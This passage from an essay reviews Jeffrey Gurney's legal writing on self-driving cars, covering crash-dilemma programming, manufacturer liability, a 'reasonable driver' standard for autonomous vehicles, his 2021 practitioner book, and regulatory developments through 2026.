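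He reasons that the algorithm probably could not tell who was at fault, so it would compare the death of one occupant with the deaths of a busload of children. But the car does not have to decide fault, because a court would do that later, using recorded data showing that the bus was in the wrong lane. If the court then applied the law as Gurney describes it, hitting the bus would cost the manufacturer little, while driving off might lead to a lawsuit.

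The prediction makes more sense if manufacturers do not trust courts to decide these cases correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are forty children on the bus, that each death would cost $5 million, and that the occupant's family would have an even chance of winning. Driving off the bridge then has an expected cost of $2.5 million. Hitting the bus could cost $200 million, so even a 1.25 percent chance of losing that case would make the expected costs equal. A cautious company might well think the risk of losing before a jury is that high. Gurney's conclusion therefore depends on a premise about unpredictable juries that is missing from his legal analysis.

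### Who should decide

Gurney rejects a ban on self-driving cars as a way to avoid these choices because he expects the cars to save far more people than they kill. He compares them to vaccines, which also have rare fatal side effects. But he worries about how the public would react to a single terrible crash. Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford, made a similar point to the press, contrasting one "machine kills child" headline with the 30,000 obituaries a year for people killed by human drivers.

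Gurney argues, as he had in 2013, that requiring operators to pay constant attention would defeat a major purpose of the cars, and he doubts that people would comply. Even an attentive operator might have too little time to act, or might grab the wheel just as the car was about to avoid the crash. He also rejects having the car choose at random, although this would not discourage people from wearing helmets. He argues that manufacturers have time to plan and that no jury would accept random choice as the reason a baby died.

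In an online poll about the Tunnel Problem, 44 percent of participating readers of the robotics site Robohub wanted the passenger to choose the car's response, 33 percent the government and 12 percent the manufacturer. Sixty-four percent would have had the car kill the child. Robohub's readers don't represent the general public, but the results show why letting owners decide might be popular and dangerous for everyone else.

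Millar had compared the owner to a patient who chooses their own treatment. Gurney replies that a patient's choice does not directly endanger other people, and that airline passengers do not choose their pilot's ethics. The manufacturer has the expertise and will probably pay for many of the crashes, but competitors would use advertising, such as Gurney's imagined slogan "ACME will kill your family," to attract buyers, who would prefer a car that protects them.

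The government could instead issue what Gurney calls a "Safety Protocol," a set of ethical rules for programmers. It could include a safe harbor that gives some form of immunity to manufacturers that follow the rules. He suggests banning choices based on race, gender, religion and similar grounds, and ranking property damage below injury and injury below death. Rules from elected officials would have more legitimacy than rules from a company's engineers, and manufacturers would know what the law expected.

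But strict rankings work badly when outcomes are uncertain. In Gurney's example, one option has a 90 percent chance of causing $400,000 in property damage, and the other has a 0.00001 percent chance of severely injuring someone. A car that always puts people before property accepts an expected loss of $360,000 to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of injury, which makes sense only if preventing the injury is worth at least $3.6 trillion.

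Gurney therefore adds a rule to minimize expected harm, which always produces an answer, and keeps the strict rules as limits on it. He does not say which should take priority when they conflict. If the strict rules do, the car incurs a $360,000 cost to avoid a tiny risk. If minimizing expected harm does, the car can again kill a person to save a Boeing. Gurney leaves the exact programming outside the article's scope, but a working Safety Protocol would have to settle which takes priority.

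### Immunity, and who goes unpaid

The article ends by proposing rules for liability. If the manufacturer's technology caused the emergency, the manufacturer would pay for the harm. If someone else caused it, the manufacturer would be immune from civil suits unless the algorithm's choice was egregious. Punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's loss to punish the defendant, would require a completely unreasonable choice, such as killing a baby to avoid a dent. Courts could use the car's recorder to decide who caused the emergency. Gurney notes that Nevada and California already required self-driving cars to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

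This would remove the manufacturer's reason to leave a dangerous human driver in control. In the Trolley Problem, the car could save the five pedestrians, and the human driver would be liable for the death of the one. But that pedestrian's family could collect only from the driver and the driver's insurer, which may not be enough. In 2013, Gurney had worried that injured people would be unable to recover from manufacturers, yet here he would bar some of them from doing so, including people the car hit on purpose. A compensation fund might have addressed both concerns, but he does not propose one.

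Lin thinks programmers have a responsibility to make better decisions than a surprised driver would, which is a reason to expect more of manufacturers. The law makes allowances for a startled driver who swerves the wrong way, because the driver had no time to think. Programmers, Lin writes in a passage that Gurney quotes in a footnote, "make potentially life-and-death decisions under no truly urgent time-constraint."

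Gurney uses the same gap in time to argue the opposite. He thinks courts should not find that the programmer intended the death, because the programmer writes the code long before the crash and does not know who the victim will be. Gurney cites a comparable example from the legal scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, in which a baseball player knows that some foul balls will land in the stands but does not commit battery when one hits a fan.

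Gurney is probably right about intent, but Lin's point matters more for negligence. Gurney suggests that the emergency doctrine, which excuses people who had to act "without time for reflection," might cover a self-driving car that chooses badly. Even if the car had only half a second to act, its programmers may have had years to plan its response, so a court would have good reason to refuse them that excuse.

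## The manufacturer as driver, and the book for practising lawyers

Courts developed the emergency doctrine for human drivers, so when Gurney borrowed it in 2016, he was already judging the car much as a court would judge a driver. In 2017 he made that comparison his main rule for civil liability in "Imputing Driverhood: Applying a Reasonable Driver Standard to Accidents Caused by Autonomous Vehicles," the fourth chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, edited by Lin and colleagues and published by Oxford University Press. Antea Anđelić, who reviewed the collection, summarizes Gurney's position as holding the technology's developers as responsible as drivers when a self-driving car causes harm.

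### How the standard would work

To impute something in law is to attribute it to someone who did not do it. For example, if a delivery driver on the job carelessly hits a pedestrian, the law attributes the driver's negligence to the employer, who pays even though someone else was driving.

The reasonable driver standard works similarly when the driver is a computer. Software cannot owe a duty of care or pay damages, so the manufacturer takes the driver's place in the lawsuit. The court compares how the car drove with how a reasonable driver would have driven in the same situation. If the car drove worse and someone was hurt as a result, the manufacturer pays damages.

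This differs from the negligence claim that people can already bring against a manufacturer. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, a trade article, expects plaintiffs to turn to product liability when the vehicle is the "driver." One version of that claim requires proof that the manufacturer did not use reasonable care in planning or designing the product, so it concerns what engineers did, perhaps years before the crash. Under the reasonable driver standard, the company would pay if the car drove carelessly, even if the engineers had been extremely careful. For the company, this comes close to strict liability for bad driving, although a jury would hear something much like an ordinary traffic case.

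The idea of a non-human driver already had some official support. In a letter published in February 2016 and described in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Autonomous vehicles*, NHTSA acknowledged that no human occupant of Google's planned car could meet the federal definition of a "driver", and it was willing to treat the driving system as the driver instead. But NHTSA was interpreting equipment standards and did not address who pays after a crash.

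Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, soon tried the idea in court. In January 2018 he sued General Motors over a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. The parties settled before the court ruled on the theory.

### A car runs a red light

Suppose a driverless taxi is facing a low sun, and its software mistakes a red light for green. The taxi enters the intersection and hits a cyclist who is crossing on green. The cyclist has a broken leg and $60,000 in losses.

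In a design-defect claim under the risk-utility test, the cyclist would have the same burden as the driver of the stalled van. Experts would have to use the taxi's data to show that the sun caused the error, and the cyclist's lawyer would have to propose an affordable fix, such as a second camera that works in glare.

The cyclist could do all of this and still lose, because the second camera might cost more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera costs $200 and the company has 50,000 taxis, for a total of $10 million. If glare would cause 50 injuries over the life of the fleet, at an average cost of $100,000, the camera would prevent only $5 million in harm. The design would then not be defective, even though the taxi ran a red light and broke the cyclist's leg.

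Under the reasonable driver standard, the cyclist would bring an ordinary negligence claim. *Balancing Liabilities in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2017) divides negligence into five elements, which would apply as follows:

- Duty: drivers owe reasonable care to cyclists, and the company stands in for the driver.
- Breach: a reasonable driver stops at a red light, and one who cannot see the signal slows down. In many states, breaking a traffic law is itself negligence or evidence of it.
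- "But-for" causation: the collision would not have happened if the taxi had stopped.
- Proximate causation: a collision with cross traffic is exactly the kind of harm that makes running a red light careless.
- Physical harm: the cyclist has a broken leg.

A witness and the signal's timing records might be enough to prove the breach. The cyclist no longer has to identify a defect, propose another design, or explain why the software made the mistake. The company could still argue that the cyclist was partly to blame, or that the taxi was making way for an ambulance.

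The standard therefore changes who wins some cases, as well as reducing the cost of experts, which was Gurney's main practical complaint in 2013. In the example, the company could reasonably decide not to buy the cameras, but it would still have to pay the people its taxis hit. The savings on experts are largest when the driving error is obvious. If both sides say they had the right of way, or the taxi merged into a gap that may have been too small, the parties would probably still need an expert to reconstruct the crash.

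### A careful human or a better machine

"Reasonable" could mean as good as a careful person or as good as a well-built machine. The difference matters because Gurney expected the machines to be better. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) cites the 2017 chapter among works in which autonomous vehicles are expected to reduce deaths and injuries significantly.

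For example, a pedestrian might step out 100 feet ahead of a car going 35 miles an hour. The car covers about 51 feet a second and needs roughly 60 feet of hard braking to stop. A careful human driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 77 feet before braking and hits the pedestrian at more than 25 miles an hour. A computer that reacts in half a second stops the car about 14 feet short of the pedestrian.

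Now suppose this car's computer is slow to identify what it detects and also takes a second and a half to respond. It has driven as well as a careful human, so under a human standard the pedestrian recovers nothing, even though a better machine would have avoided the crash.

*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on modeling traffic law in software, favors comparing an autonomous vehicle with a human driver because people can reasonably expect the vehicle to be as safe as a human doing the same task. Skadden expected courts to impose a relatively high standard, partly because people expect the cars to be much safer than human drivers. It added that products liability law generally accepts that no product can be completely safe.

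Ryan Abbott, a law professor, would use both standards at different times. According to InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law*, he thinks a court should ask whether a reasonable person would have run the red light, and ignore what happened inside the AI. But once automation is practical, he would judge human drivers by what a reasonable self-driving car would have done. Abbott concedes that people who cause accidents would then almost always be liable.

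The careful human driver seems the better starting point. Jurors know what careful driving looks like, but they would need experts to tell them what a good machine can do, and the cost problem would return. A machine standard would also rise whenever a competitor improved its cars. But under the human standard, companies would have little reason to use abilities that people lack. Negligence law offers a partial answer, since courts can consider a person's unusual skill and might do the same for a car whose sensors work in the dark.

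The safety record of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, shows why a good average cannot replace either standard. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This is a strong argument for allowing the cars on the road, but it does not help decide whether a car drove carelessly in a particular crash, just as a clean record does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light.

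### When two companies build the car

The car and its driving software often come from different companies. Waymo, for instance, has installed its system in cars built by Jaguar. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Addressing Manufacturers’ Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars* discusses the claims a passenger could bring against the carmaker, the software developer and the dealer if a fully autonomous car drove off the road into a wall.

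If "driver" means whoever supplied the driving system, the software developer should be the first party held liable. Anđelić's summary of the chapter refers to technology developers, and in his 2013 abstract Gurney likewise placed liability on the manufacturer of the self-driving technology. This works well when the software steers the car into a wall. But if the software signals the car to brake and the brakes, made by another company, fail without warning, a human driver in that position would usually not be negligent. The developer would not be either, and the passenger would need a products liability claim against the carmaker.

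The passenger may not know which of these happened, and each company has a reason to blame the other. A legislature could solve this by naming one company to pay the injured person and letting it recover from the others whatever they owe. Without such a rule, the passenger could face the same expensive technical dispute that the reasonable driver standard was supposed to avoid. The problem is smaller for a taxi fleet, where one company usually supplies the software, runs the service and maintains the cars.

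Design-defect law would therefore still be needed for failed brakes and airbags, which are not driving errors, and it could cover the hesitating computer in the pedestrian example. It also suits partly automated cars such as the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the plaintiffs complained largely about how the system let the driver stop paying attention. The reasonable driver standard makes most sense as an additional claim for cases in which the computer itself drove badly.

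### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

William Widen and Philip Koopman, who also found gaps in existing criminal law, made a similar civil proposal in 2023. They want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver." An injured person could then sue the manufacturer for negligence if its automation system drove negligently and caused a loss. The manufacturer could still raise contributory negligence and comparative fault.

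As in Gurney's chapter, the court judges the driving, and the manufacturer pays if it was negligent. Widen and Koopman are more specific about how to establish this rule. A statute would spare judges from deciding whether a computer can be a driver, and it could settle who pays when several companies are involved. But each state would have to pass one, and an injured person's rights might differ from state to state.

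Their proposal also fits the way federal and state governments divide power over cars. The American Association for Justice, an organization of plaintiffs' lawyers, explained in 2018 that the federal government protects its authority over vehicle design and performance, while states keep primary control over licensing, traffic rules, tort liability and insurance. If the computer counts only as equipment, a manufacturer can argue that federal rules displace a state claim about its design. That argument worked in 2000, when the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a state-law claim that a Honda should have had an airbag, because the claim conflicted with a federal standard that gave carmakers a choice. But a claim that the computer drove through a red light looks much more like a matter for the states.

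### The book

Gurney's longest work on the subject is *Automated Vehicle Law: Legal Liability, Regulation, and Data Security* (American Bar Association, 2021, ISBN 9781641057226). Some references date it to 2020, but the bookseller Lehmanns gives a publication date of June 21, 2021. The book covers background on automated vehicles, their regulation, civil liability for crashes, data security and privacy, and criminal law.

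According to the synopsis at Blackwell's, the book is a reference guide that gives lawyers the authority and context to apply existing law to new facts. The synopsis describes its readers as lawyers who help shape policy and design, bring or defend crash cases, protect privacy, and prosecute or defend the people who use the vehicles. Gurney argued in his articles that the state should generally not punish operators for what a car does while driving itself, but lawyers in these prosecutions have to work with the law as it is.

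The book's clearest additions to Gurney's earlier work are regulation, data security and privacy. In the 2016 article, stored sensor data mattered mainly as evidence of who caused an emergency. Practicing lawyers also face questions about who may collect that data, who may see it and how a company must protect it. The book seems to have no published reviews, and the synopsis does not indicate whether Gurney recommends the reasonable driver standard in it.

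### What has changed since 2021

The synopsis describes an industry with "limited current commercial activity." That was fair in 2021, when Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in part of the Phoenix area. A year later, Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future* still reported that no fully autonomous vehicles were commercially available, which was true of cars a person could buy. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. Some lawyers were by then routinely handling crashes involving driverless cars.

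Federal regulation has changed less than the industry. The two bills in Congress that the American Association for Justice was writing about would have expanded federal oversight while preserving common-law liability claims. Neither became law, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive statute by the end of 2025. NHTSA acted under its existing powers instead. On June 29, 2021, eight days after the book's listed publication date, it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. In 2022 it revised its occupant-protection standards to allow for vehicles without a steering wheel, which reduced the need for interpretations like the one in the Google letter. Any guide completed before June 2021 needs updating on both points.

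States have been more willing to restrict the companies. In addition to the notices its police could issue from July 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

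A careful human would not drive into a closed construction zone, so the cars probably fell below even the lower version of the reasonable driver standard. But nobody was hurt, so nobody could sue under Gurney's proposal or under products liability. California limited where the company could drive, roughly as it might limit a dangerous driver. That comes close to treating the company as the driver, but through regulation rather than tort law.

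### Gurney's later writing

Gurney's latest known publication on vehicles is the 2022 chapter *Unintended Externalities of Highly Automated Vehicles*, and his last known talk on the subject is the 2019 state bar lecture. In the chapter, he moves from individual crashes to effects on people who may never ride in the cars. For example, fewer road deaths would mean fewer organ donors. Fewer traffic stops might improve relations between police and racial minorities but might also create opportunities for the illegal drug trade, since police sometimes find drugs after stopping a car for a minor violation. The chapter also covers gains in health and personal relationships when people no longer have to drive, and the disruption of the airplane industry.
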